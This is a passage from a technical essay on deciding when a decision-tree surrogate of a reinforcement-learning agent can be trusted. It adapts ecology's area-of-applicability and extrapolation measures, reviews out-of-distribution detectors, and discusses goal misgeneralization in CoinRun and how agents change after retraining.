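Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, took simplicity further. An existing detector called DEXTER calculates 794 statistics for each variable over a short window of time, and DEEDEE replaces them with two. The abstract describes the first as an average over an episode, but the published algorithm takes the average over a window, which was 10 steps long in the experiments. The second is a kernel similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones in the window:

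k = s × exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σ (x_last − xᵢ)².

If a car's speed has been constant, d is 0 and the similarity k equals s, which the researchers set to 1.5. If the latest speed differs by 1 metre per second from each of the nine before it, d is 9, and with σ = 3 the similarity drops to 0.55. The similarity therefore responds to sudden changes in speed, while the average responds to changes in its overall level. When a car holds a steady 45 metres per second, the similarity stays at its maximum, so only the average shows that the input is unfamiliar.

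DEEDEE passes the two numbers for each variable to an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual points end up alone after few splits, which gives them a high score. The final score is the mean over all variables.

The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole, reaching for a target and pushing an object. Some tests added noise to the agent's observations or to the state and action themselves, and the noise persisted from one step to the next. Others changed the agent's actions, the mass of its body or the forces on it. The table gives the mean AUROC for each group, calculated from the published results.

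| Shift | Tests | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the observations | 12 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Noise in the states and actions | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Changed actions, masses or forces | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

DEEDEE did best on persistent noise and also beat two general methods for detecting changes in a series. The text reports that it outperformed PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but the published figures show that it did so in 11. In the other, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. On four of the five severe changes to the reaching task, PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65 to 0.72. DEEDEE's clearest advantage is that it trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

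Aljaafari and colleagues labelled the steps before each fault as normal and those after it as faulty. Drift can inflate scores from this comparison, so their AUROCs may be somewhat too high, and the ranking may not hold in other tests. In Mittag and colleagues' November test, which controlled for drift and used different faults, PEDM slightly outperformed DEXTER. That test did not include DEEDEE.

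DEEDEE handles each variable separately, so like MESS it would miss a car that holds 18 metres per second with a 12-metre gap. It also averages over the variables, which weakens a warning about any single one. With 50 variables, an extreme speed gets only a fiftieth of the weight in the score, while MESS would flag it even if the other 49 were normal.

### Inputs new to the agent and inputs new to the surrogate

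Researchers designed these detectors to warn that an agent has left the conditions it was trained for. A surrogate's reader needs to know whether the reference data support the surrogate. An agent can be within its training conditions where the data don't support the surrogate, or outside them where the data do, as the four cases of familiarity showed for speeds and gaps. Faults in the dynamics can also take an agent outside its training conditions even when the states are not new.

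Suppose the driving agent's brakes wear out, so that braking slows the car by 1.5 metres per second each second instead of 3. At 25 metres per second with a 35-metre gap, the agent brakes, and PEDM raises an alarm because the car is slowing far less than predicted. The alarm is correct, since the agent never trained with weak brakes and may crash. But the agent's policy depends only on the speed and the gap, which are both familiar, so it brakes exactly as it did in the recordings, and the tree predicts this correctly. An engineer who discarded the tree's explanation because of the alarm would lose a correct account of the agent when it was most needed. A few seconds later, the weak brakes may bring the car to a gap shorter than any in the recordings, and the tree will then be extrapolating beyond its data too.

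Late observations cause a different confusion. If the sensor reports a gap of 45 metres when the true gap is already 35, the agent keeps its speed. The tree predicts this correctly if given the sensor's reading but wrongly if given the true gap, and no distance measure would flag either value.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the car travels at 38 metres per second, a speed the agent encountered in training but the engineers never recorded. A nearest-neighbour detector fitted to the training states finds a close match, but the same formula fitted to the reference data finds nothing within 8 metres per second. A detector's relevance to the surrogate therefore depends mainly on the data the engineers fit it to.

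In practice, the distinction between inputs new to the agent and inputs new to its surrogate is less sharp, because researchers often don't fit detectors to the agent's training data either. The LunarLander agent trained for 210,000 steps, but the detectors were fitted to 30 episodes of at most 500 steps each, all played by the finished agent. A detector might therefore flag a clumsy approach of the kind common in early training only because the recordings don't include one. If engineers fitted a surrogate to the same 30 episodes, the warning would be better evidence that the surrogate is extrapolating than that the situation is new to the agent.

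The agent's internal features could also be more useful for this purpose than for OOD detection. A network calculates its output from its final features, so two states with the same features get the same action. Li and colleagues identified this as a flaw in image classifiers, because a dog with a cat's features gets a cat's label, but it helps someone trying to predict the agent. If a new state has almost the same features as a recorded one, the agent will very probably respond in the same way, however different the two states look from outside. The recordings would then contain the agent's likely action, but the tree, which works from speed and gap, could still predict a different one.

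## Building an area of applicability for an agent's surrogate

The case for giving a driving tree an area of applicability has three premises:

1. Engineers know how well the tree matches the agent only at the reference states.
2. Agreement tends to fall as states get further from the reference states.
3. Engineers can measure new states in the same variables as the reference states.

If all three hold, distance from the reference states shows where the data no longer support an explanation. Meyer and Pebesma write that their method is not restricted to spatial data, but they tested it only on maps. Apparently no one has published a test of it, or of MESS or ExDet, on a surrogate of an agent. The claim that these methods transfer to such a surrogate is therefore an inference that is only as strong as its premises.

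### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of almost any species model, because nobody can observe a species in the climate of 2080. It holds less well for agents, since engineers can often put an agent in a new state and see what it does.

The second premise depends on how abruptly the agent and the surrogate change. Suppose that both return a number, such as a braking force, and let t be the reference state nearest to a new state x. Then

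|g(x) − π(x)| ≤ |g(t) − π(t)| + |g(x) − g(t)| + |π(x) − π(t)|.

The first term on the right is the disagreement that the engineers measured at t. The other two are how much the surrogate and the agent change between t and x. If the surrogate is a tree and x and t fall in the same leaf, its output doesn't change. In that case, if the measured disagreement is 0.1 metres per second squared and the agent's braking changes by at most 0.2 for each metre of gap, the disagreement is at most 0.7 at 3 metres from t and at most 2.1 at 10 metres.

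This limit rises with distance, but the actual disagreement may not. An agent that chooses between discrete actions has no such limit, because it can switch from keeping its speed to braking within a centimetre. The argument still requires some gradualness, because without it, agreement at a recorded state would be no evidence about a state one metre away, and the area of applicability would shrink to the recorded states.

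The few relevant measurements on surrogates are mixed. Eshbaugh found that fidelity collapsed in one unsampled tail of the income distribution and held steady in the other. In Burger's experiment, the surrogates fitted worst where their data were densest. Farooq and Iqbal's trees and networks disagreed mostly when several drones were in range of each other, a common situation in their recordings. Distance from the data is therefore only one cause of disagreement. Similarly, Meyer and Pebesma note that a map's error at a very dissimilar place is unknown, but not necessarily large. The second premise likewise supports only the claim that a surrogate's error far from its data is unknown.

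The third premise is easy to satisfy if the surrogate's inputs are numbers that the engineers can record in any state. It fails if the agent also reacts to something they did not record. Distances between the recorded numbers must also reflect how similar the states are, which is doubtful for images and for codes that stand for categories.

### The procedure

Adapting the method to a surrogate takes six steps.

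1. Choose the variables. These should cover what the agent observes, including variables that the surrogate ignores.
2. Take as reference points the states in which the engineers compared the surrogate with the agent.
3. Standardise the variables and weight each one by how much the surrogate uses it.
4. Divide the reference states into folds, keeping all states from one episode together.
5. Calculate each reference state's DI from the nearest state in a different fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers.
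6. Refit the surrogate without each fold in turn and count how often it disagrees with the agent on the states left out.

The last step replaces cross-validated error with cross-validated disagreement:

ε = (1/n) Σ 1[ g₋ᵢ(sᵢ) ≠ π(sᵢ) ],

where g₋ᵢ is the surrogate fitted without the fold that contains state sᵢ, and the bracket counts 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Inside the area, engineers can expect the surrogate to disagree with the agent at about this rate on average. Outside it, they have no estimate.

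The reference states in step 2 depend on how the engineers built the tree. If they also recorded states that the tree reached, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, those can serve as reference points too. If the fitting algorithm used only a sample of the records, as VIPER does, the engineers should score the finished tree on the full set before using that set as reference data.

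Step 3 can hide variables that matter to the agent. Farooq and Iqbal's trees split on only 32 to 38 of their 50 features, so a weighted index would ignore at least 12. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) describes a test of whether the variables important to a surrogate also matter to the agent. Shuffling those variables changed the agent's behaviour significantly. This test can't find a variable that the agent uses and the surrogate ignores, but engineers could shuffle every variable in the agent's input and count how often its action changes. Weights based on these counts would be more relevant to an explanation of the agent because they would describe the agent's own use of each variable.

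A ready-made alternative for trees is to weight each variable by how much its splits improve the fit in total. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026) uses such weights, together with the threshold rule in step 5, for a model of forests in the Carpathian Mountains.

If the agent chooses at random, the engineers also have to define what counts as a disagreement. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree to three sampled actions per state. The tree's first choice matched the agent's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, and its top three choices included that action in 99.9%. Either figure could be the basis for ε, but they would give readers very different impressions.

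### Episode folds in a constructed example

Random folds put nearly identical states from the same episode in both the fitting data and the held-out data. Linnenbrink and colleagues observe that random cross-validation of maps gives very high accuracy that applies only to a limited area.

The following numbers are made up to show this effect. The engineers record five short drives in which a car travels at a steady 20 metres per second, so only the gap varies.

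| Drive | Gaps (m) | Agent's action | Distance to the nearest state in another drive (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 16, 17 | Brake | 7, 6, 5 |
| B | 22, 23, 24 | Brake | 5, 6, 7 |
| C | 32, 33, 34 | Keep speed | 8, 8, 7 |
| D | 41, 42, 43 | Keep speed | 7, 8, 9 |
| E | 53, 54, 55 | Keep speed | 10, 11, 12 |

The average distance between pairs of states is 16.5 metres. A tree with one split, halfway between the two actions, predicts braking at gaps of 28 metres or less. The agent actually brakes at gaps of up to 30 metres and speeds up at gaps above 65 metres, but the recordings don't show this.

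Suppose the engineers first ignore the drives and make each state its own fold, the extreme case of random folds. Every state is 1 metre from its nearest neighbour, so the threshold is a DI of 1/16.5, or 0.06. The refitted trees predict all 15 held-out actions correctly, so the cross-validated disagreement is zero.

They then make each drive a fold. The 12 in the last column counts as an outlier, so the threshold is 11 metres, or a DI of 0.67. Without drive C, the tree's split moves to 32.5 metres, so the tree wrongly predicts braking at 32 metres. The other 14 predictions are correct, so the disagreement rate is 1 in 15, or 6.7%.

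Five new drives show which result is more useful.

| New drive | Gaps (m) | DI | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 12, 13 | 0.12–0.24 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 27, 28, 29 | 0.18–0.24 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 37, 38, 39 | 0.12–0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 47, 48, 49 | 0.24–0.30 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | 70, 71, 72 | 0.91–1.03 | 3 of 3 |

With one state per fold, all 15 new states are outside the area, although the tree agrees with the agent on 11 of them. With one drive per fold, the first four drives are inside and the fifth is outside. The tree disagrees with the agent in 1 of the 12 states inside (8.3%, close to the cross-validated rate of 6.7%) and in all three states outside.

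The example works this neatly because the agent starts to speed up at 65 metres. If it had started at 58 metres, the tree would have been wrong at gaps well inside the area.

BORG's *Area of Applicability and Extrapolation Detection*, a guide to a software package for checking models, shows a similar change in simulated spatial data. Of 300 new points, 13.3% were inside the area when the threshold was based on leaving out single points, and 24.3% when it was based on spatial blocks. The rule for setting the threshold also changed, from the mean plus one standard deviation to the 95th percentile, which may explain part of the difference.

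Whether to use whole episodes as folds depends on what readers will ask about. Meyer and colleagues argue that cross-validation should imitate the conditions in which people will use the model. One of their methods groups the reference points into folds so that held-out points are about as far from the fitting data as new points are from the reference data. Holding out single drives is suitable if readers will ask about further drives on the same roads. For questions about roads that nobody recorded, the engineers should hold out all the drives from one road at a time, because holding out single drives would probably make the estimate too optimistic.

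### Categories and images

Dmitruka and Freivalds' agent controls a power grid by switching elements between busbars, the shared conductors inside a substation. Their tree has 100 leaves, and its first rule concerns which busbar element 8 is connected to. If engineers code the two busbars as 1 and 2, every switch moves the state by the same distance before weighting, even though one switch may hardly affect the flow of power and another may redirect most of it.

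A simple solution is for the engineers to compare the new state only with reference states in the same categories, using the numerical variables to measure distance. If no reference state matches, they would flag the new state. This is practical for a few important categorical variables, but 20 yes-or-no variables already have more than a million combinations.

In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) applied a similar idea to census records. They used the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training data. An ordinary hull would include a person who is half nurse and half farmer, so they excluded points that mix categories this way. Of 16,281 test records, 52% were outside the hull of the 32,561 training records. For 7% of the test records, no training record had the same combination of gender,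 race, country of origin, marital status and class of work.

One of these records was for an unmarried 55-year-old manager from Thailand with a master's degree. When the researchers let the job category change, the closest point in the hull was a single 26-year-old Thai woman in clerical work. Yousefzadeh and Cao want explanations to report when a model extrapolates, in which features and by how much. An explanation of an agent could do the same by listing the nearest recorded state beside the new one.

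Pixel distance is a poor guide for images, because a change in the light can alter every pixel while a pedestrian alters only a few. Engineers can instead measure distance between a network's internal representations. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for satellite data. It represents each location by an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a network, and measures the average distance to the five nearest training locations. It repeats the measurement with a sparse code, which describes the embedding using a few active features.

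The researchers score each distance measure by its rank correlation with the size of the prediction error. Engineers could compare representations of an agent's screen the same way, replacing prediction error with the surrogate's disagreement with the agent. They would need to choose how to scale the features, since scaling changes which ones dominate the distance.

### Convex hulls and distance in many dimensions

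In two dimensions, a convex hull seems a natural boundary for the reference data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that it becomes useless when there are many. They define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and cite a theorem about N points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull approaches 1 if N is greater than

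2^(d/2) / d,

and 0 if N is smaller. For 20 variables this number is 51, for 50 it is about 671,000, and for 100 it is about 11 trillion. Farooq and Iqbal's 100,000 states with 50 features would be too few.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs and handwritten digits. They picked some of a trained image network's 512 internal features at random and checked how many test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 10 features, at least 90% were inside in each of three collections. With 30 features, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. Since networks perform very well on such images, they conclude that being outside the hull is weak evidence that a model will fail.

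*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) also calls the hull useless as a check when there are more dimensions than observations, because almost every new point is outside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes a hull enlarged by a margin so that the check rejects fewer points.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies that the data have fewer dimensions than features. Bonnasse-Gahot trained image classifiers with 128 features in the last hidden layer, then used a second network to compress these features to four or eight numbers. The compression preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and almost all test images were inside the hull in the compressed space.

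The two sides disagree about which space to measure in. Balestriero and colleagues had already noted that data along a single curve can need many dimensions if the curve bends through all of them. For a car on a roundabout, the angle alone gives its position on the ring, but the hull depends on both map coordinates. Suppose the ring has a radius of 20 metres and the engineers recorded 12 evenly spaced positions. A new position on the ring, halfway between two recorded ones, is 0.7 metres outside the hull, while the middle of the island is inside it. The hull therefore ranks the two incorrectly. Distance to the nearest recorded position ranks them correctly, since it is 5.2 metres for the new position and 20 metres for the middle of the island.

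Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether the hull or distance better predicted errors. With 16 compressed dimensions, about half the test images were inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted much more reliably than hull membership whether the classifier was right. Images far from the training data were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, and those just outside it were usually classified correctly. Some distance measures did not show this advantage for a simple network that performed poorly on colour photographs. These results concern a model's errors about the world, so they support the second premise only by analogy.

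Real data can also fall outside the hull when the theorem suggests they should be inside. Yousefzadeh and Cao studied medical records with 23 features. By the formula, 126 evenly spread points would be enough, but about 15% of test records were outside the hull of 838,860 training records. Patients are not spread evenly through a ball, and a model's predictions most need checking for unusual patients, such as a man with severe kidney disease.

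With many variables, the DI can give nearly the same value to ordinary and unusual states. For example, if 50 variables are independent and normally distributed, two states are typically 10 units apart, and the nearest of 100,000 reference states is about 6.5 units from an ordinary new state, which gives a DI of 0.65. Moving the new state's speed three standard deviations from the average raises its DI only to about 0.69. Real variables are usually correlated, which reduces the problem. Weighting the variables or using fewer of them also helps. Engineers can check for the problem by moving one important variable far outside its range and seeing whether the DI crosses the threshold.

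### Rules with no outer limit

A tree's prediction stays the same beyond its last split, so whether it matches the agent there depends entirely on what the agent does. The braking rule is right at any DI if the agent brakes at every high speed, but wrong from 33 metres per second upward if the agent switches to swerving at that speed. Above the threshold, a higher DI is therefore weak evidence that the tree is wrong.

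Engineers can show the missing limits by printing the recorded range beside each rule. The braking rule in the three-leaf tree would then read "brake if the gap is 40 metres or less and the speed is above 20 metres per second (recorded up to 30)". This takes no distance calculation, but a reader would still need the DI to notice an unrecorded combination of values within those ranges.

### Ordinary states in an unusual order

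Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether detectors can detect a change in how observations relate over time. They added noise to an agent's observations throughout each episode and, at a random moment, made each noise value depend on earlier ones without changing the overall size of the noise. In the simplest test, where the observations were only noise, PEDM, which scores single steps, had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50 for two kinds of dependence. Their own detector, DEXTER, which uses 10 steps at a time, had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83.

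To decide when to raise an alarm, they accumulate scores that are higher than normal:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where A_t is the score at step t and Ā is the average score in normal data. For the threshold, they take the highest total from each held-out normal episode and choose a value that only 1% of episodes exceed. This keeps the rate of false alarms per episode low, which matters because one episode contains many steps and therefore many chances for a false alarm. In the same simple test, the alarm came after 20 to 28 steps on average, while the equivalent rule for PEDM gave no alarm within 200.

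Engineers could adapt the area of applicability by treating each window of 10 states as one point. They might describe each window by the average and change of each variable, then hold out whole episodes as before. Some faults, such as delayed observations, would still be hard to detect. In Mittag and colleagues' tests with such delays, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also have flagged about 85% of the normal ones, even with the best detector.

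If the agent chooses its action from the current state alone, an unusual order of earlier states is no reason to doubt that the tree matches the agent now. A window is useful if the agent has a memory, or if the explanation describes a sequence, such as "the car will slow down for five seconds and then speed up again".

### Querying the agent directly

The main difference from ecology is that engineers can often query the agent by giving it a state and recording its action. If a reader asks about a car at 45 metres per second with a 35-metre gap, the engineers can set up that state in the simulator and see whether the agent brakes. The result is much better evidence of whether the surrogate is right there than any measure of distance from its data.

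While the agent is driving, the engineers can see its action in the current state without a query. But an explanation usually also includes a claim about what the agent would have done in a different state, for example that it would have kept its speed with a gap of 45 metres. The engineers can query the agent in that state too, so two queries would check both parts of the explanation that the passenger received from the three-leaf tree.

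A query needs a complete input. An agent that sees camera images can't respond to a speed and a gap alone, and one with a memory also needs a history. If the agent chooses its actions with some randomness, one query may not show its usual action. For example, an agent that brakes 70% of the time in some state will do something else in about three queries out of ten.

An extrapolation flag is still useful when engineers can't query the agent or can't run enough queries. For example, the reader may describe only part of a hypothetical state. Qian and colleagues tested people's understanding of a tree with questions that gave the values of three features, such as 6,909.6 for feature 2. The agent's full state includes more features, so those three values don't specify a single state to query. The engineers can still check whether the recordings contain similar values of the three features.

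Other agents are difficult or impossible to query. Testing an emergency manoeuvre with a real car is dangerous, and the owner of a commercial agent may charge for each query or allow none. An auditor who has only the agent's logs can calculate a dissimilarity index (DI) from them but can't query the agent for its action in another situation.

A third case is a general claim, such as "The agent brakes whenever it is close and fast", which covers more states than anyone could query. If the engineers query 300 randomly chosen states and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 1%, but only for the distribution they sampled from. The area of applicability shows which part of the general claim the recordings support.

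If queries are limited, it makes sense to use them on flagged states. Meyer and Pebesma recommend using the DI to decide where to collect more data, and they note that the effect of new samples on the area is quick to calculate. Engineers who keep the weights fixed can therefore compare possible queries before running any, and choose the one that would bring the most flagged states inside the area.

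In the constructed example, the fifth new drive was outside the area. Suppose the engineers query the agent at a gap of 71 metres and learn that it speeds up. The tree gains a leaf that predicts speeding up at gaps above 63 metres, halfway between 55 and 71, and now predicts the whole fifth drive correctly. When the query is treated as its own fold, the threshold rises from 11 to 12 metres and the area extends to 83 metres. Cross-validated disagreement rises from 1 in 15 to 2 in 16, because no tree fitted without the query could predict speeding up. The point density beyond 67 metres is 1, because a single query supports all the predictions there. A second query at 80 metres would therefore be worthwhile.

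Engineers can also use queries to test the flags, by comparing how often the surrogate's output differs from the agent's in, say, 200 flagged states and 200 unflagged ones chosen at random. Sorting the queried states by DI would also extend the curve of disagreement against distance beyond the range that cross-validation tested. Repeating this experiment over several agents and types of surrogate would directly test whether the method transfers to agents' surrogates, which has not yet been done.

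## When the inputs look familiar and the explanation still fails

MESS, ExDet and the dissimilarity index (DI) use only the variables the engineers recorded. If those values look ordinary, the measures give no warning, but the explanation may be wrong. The agent may respond to something the engineers did not record, two explanations may fit the recordings equally well, or the agent may have changed since the engineers recorded it.

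### Variables that nobody recorded

Suppose the driving agent brakes at gaps of up to 40 metres on dry roads and up to 50 metres in rain, but the engineers recorded only speed and gap. At a gap of 45 metres, the tree predicts "keep the current speed". If it rained in 5% of the recorded states with that gap, the prediction is right 95% of the time. In a week when it rains 60% of the time, it is right only 40% of the time.

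Write x for the recorded variables and h for the unrecorded one. The relation that the tree learns is

P(a | x) = Σ π(a | x, h) P(h | x),

summed over the values of h. The agent's policy π is the same in both weeks, but P(a | x) changes because rain has become more common. What looks like a conditional shift in the recorded variables can therefore be a covariate shift in a variable that nobody recorded.

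Something similar may have happened to models of Hector's dolphin, an endangered species found only in New Zealand. *Testing spatial transferability of species distribution models reveals differing habitat preferences* (Bennington, Dillingham and colleagues, 2024) describes boat surveys of three stretches of the South Island's east coast, covering 8,261 kilometres over two summers. The areas were at least 90 kilometres apart, farther than a dolphin's home range, which extends about 50 kilometres along the shore. The researchers used data on depth, salinity, the seabed and other conditions at 440 places with dolphins and 399 without. They fitted generalized additive models to one area at a time, then tested them on held-out data from the same area and on the other two areas.

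| Area used for fitting | TSS, same area | TSS, other areas | AUC, same area | AUC, other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks Peninsula | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Timaru | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Otago | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

No model did better than chance on a new coast as measured by the true skill statistic (TSS), which is 0 for random guessing. By AUC, the Banks Peninsula models ranked places slightly better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.64).

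The variables had similar ranges at Banks Peninsula and Otago, so novel conditions probably don't explain why models failed when moved between the two sites. Some combinations of values could still have been new, but the fitted relations also differed. Dolphins at Banks Peninsula favoured seabed slopes of about 4° and about 20% mud, while those at Otago favoured slopes of about 1° and a high proportion of sand. Timaru's conditions covered a much narrower range, so models fitted there probably also had to extrapolate when applied elsewhere.

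Bennington and colleagues suspect that their models lacked important variables, such as prey. On average, the models explained only about a quarter of the variation in where dolphins were. But they doubt that prey data would make the models transfer better. The dolphins' feeding habits differ between areas, and adding a missing variable improves transfer only if the response to it is the same everywhere.

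*Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* more clearly separates a changed relation from a novel environment. It compares the climates that 194 species occupy in their native ranges with those they occupy where people have introduced them, across 337 species-region pairs. The researchers used ExDet to identify climates that did not exist in the native region, and excluded them. These climates covered more than 5% of the new region in only 19 comparisons.

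Niche expansion is the share of a species' new niche that lies in climates it could have occupied in its native region but did not. It was at least 0.1 in 79 comparisons. Models fitted to the native range had a lower AUC and TSS when expansion was greater. They missed more of the places where the species lived, but their ability to identify places without it did not change significantly. An envelope measure would have accepted the climates the species expanded into, because they were not novel. The models were wrong because the species had been absent from those climates in its native region and now lived in them.

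Expansion was greater where the new region's mammal community was less like the one in the species' native region. The researchers suggest that species can spread into more climates when they leave their predators and competitors behind, as rabbits did in Australia. Predators and competitors are an unrecorded variable, like the rain. The researchers can't rule out that some species evolved, which would be closer to a change in the agent. However, most introductions happened within the last 150 years, which they consider too short for much evolution.

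Expansion probably explains only a small part of the models' loss of accuracy. Their median AUC was 0.949 in the native ranges and 0.660 in the new regions, but median expansion was only 0.0002. Some apparent errors may be predictions of suitable places that the species has not reached yet. Agents do not raise this problem, because they choose an action in every state they enter.

### Two explanations for the same recordings

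In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. Either seeking the coin or running right would have explained everything the agent did on these levels.

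When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

Whether an extrapolation measure would detect the moved coin depends on what the engineers recorded. Suppose they recorded five states, with the agent 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tiles from the end wall. In each, the coin is one tile before the wall, so it is 9, 19, 29, 39 and 49 tiles ahead of the agent. In a new level, the agent is 40 tiles from the wall and the coin is 10 tiles ahead.

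Both values are within their ranges, and the state has a MESS value of 40, but no recorded state combines the two values. With equal weights, the new state has a DI of 0.76, above the threshold of 0.50, so it is outside the area of applicability. The two distances are perfectly correlated in the recordings, which leaves ExDet's combination score undefined and makes the two explanations impossible to tell apart.

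If the engineers recorded only the distance to the wall, the new state is identical to one of the recorded states. Its DI is 0, and no measure based on that variable can flag it. The DI is also 0 if they recorded the coin but weighted the DI by a tree that doesn't use it.

Both explanations predict a move to the right while the coin is still ahead, but they differ once the agent has passed it. The table shows which surrogates are correct after that point.

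| Surrogate's rule | Coin's position | Unweighted DI | If the agent runs right | If the agent seeks the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Recorded | Flag | Wrong | Right |
| Run right | Recorded | Flag | Right | Wrong |
| Run right | Not recorded | No flag | Right | Wrong |

The flag shows that the coin is in an unfamiliar place, but not which rule the agent follows. For Langosco and colleagues' agent, a "run right" surrogate with no information about the coin would have been correct, though only by luck.

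The same surrogate would fail without warning if the agent did seek the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes such an agent, which trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level and could then handle coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also found a large improvement when they moved the coin at random in 2% of training levels. If engineers recorded one of these agents only on levels with the coin at the end, "run right" could still match its behaviour almost perfectly.

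General knowledge of how agents learn doesn't settle which explanation is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but shape tended to matter more than colour for their agents (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

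### When explanations from training remain informative

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain an agent by showing people videos of it. Another policy first takes the agent to places it seldom visits, then the agent takes over and viewers see what it does. The researchers discuss five ways in which the environment might later differ from training. They expect the videos to remain informative in three of them:

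- The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training but usually did not.
- The environment looks different, but the agent's internal representation hardly changes, for example when a section of wall is missing.
- The environment works differently in a few places, which may push the agent into an unusual state, but works as before everywhere else.

They expect the videos to help little if the agent starts in a state it could not have reached in training, or if the environment works differently everywhere. The second case matters less for a surrogate tree, which predicts only the agent's action and not what happens next. For example, if a car's brakes had worn since a video was recorded, the video would be misleading, but the tree's predictions would not be.

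If the agent ignores coins, the moved coin is an example of the missing-wall case. The DI flags the state, but "run right" is still a good explanation. To predict this, engineers would need to know what the agent's internal representation responds to, and the surrogate's variables don't contain that information.

Frost and colleagues tested only the first kind of change, with mixed results. Viewers had to pick which of three videos showed what the agent did next. Those who had seen the agent in unusual places were right 36.4% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Those who had seen ordinary recordings were right only 4% of the time, so the recordings seem to have misled them. Each group had only 10 people. When viewers instead predicted whether the agent would succeed, the kind of video they had seen made no significant difference.

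### Changes in the agent

Frost and colleagues assume that the agent's policy stays the same. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes to the policy's implementation among the possible shifts. Its example is rounding the scores an agent uses to choose its actions. Suppose the driving agent scores braking at 2.34 and keeping its speed at 2.31, so it brakes. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, both scores are 2.3, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. The speed and gap haven't changed, so no envelope measure would give a warning.

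Retraining can change an agent much more, and in ways that are hard to predict from the new task. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object, then retrained copies to reach another. They tested each agent's preferences on 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together. The retrained agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences significantly.

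After retraining, engineers therefore can't assume that the old surrogate still holds or that the agent now simply pursues its new goal. But the preferences were not random. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score, in 89.7% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. They also developed a way to predict preferences from an agent's training history, which a surrogate's reference data usually omit.

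Memory and instructions can change an agent's behaviour without any retraining. If someone tells a language-model agent to stay at least 60 metres behind other cars, it may brake at a gap of 50 metres where it previously kept its speed. A tree that uses only speed and gap can't represent this change.

Engineers could treat the agent's version and instructions as categories that must match, but then every new instruction would put all states outside the area of applicability until the engineers collected new data. An easier check is to run the changed agent on the old reference states and count how many of its actions differ from the old agent's. If few differ, the old tree probably still describes the agent well in familiar states, though the agent may have changed elsewhere.

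They can also compare the tree's predictions with the agent's actions while it is running. Suppose the cross-validated disagreement is 2%, but the tree is wrong in 14 of the last 200 states inside the area of applicability, instead of the expected 4. If the states were independent, 14 or more errors would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Since the inputs are familiar, the relation between inputs and actions has probably changed. The comparison can't show whether the cause is a changed agent or an unrecorded variable such as rain. One unusual episode could also account for all 14 errors.

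### More variables and rival surrogates

In the CoinRun example, the failure went unflagged until the coin's position was recorded. But if the agent sees images, somebody has to decide which objects in them to record.

More varied recordings can also help, but engineers need to combine them carefully. Bennington and colleagues also fitted dolphin models to two areas at once and tested each model on the third. The model for Timaru and Otago did best, with a TSS of 0.30 and an AUC of 0.79 at Banks Peninsula. The model for Banks Peninsula and Timaru failed at Otago, with a TSS of −0.03 and an AUC of 0.55. Otago has few dolphins, so in each pair that included it, most of the absences came from Otago and most of the presences from the other area. A model can then do well on held-out data partly by telling the two areas apart. The same could happen if engineers recorded mostly braking in one city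 and mostly free driving in another.

Engineers can also keep several surrogates with similar fidelity and flag a state s whenever any two of them disagree:

gᵢ(s) ≠ gⱼ(s) for some i and j.

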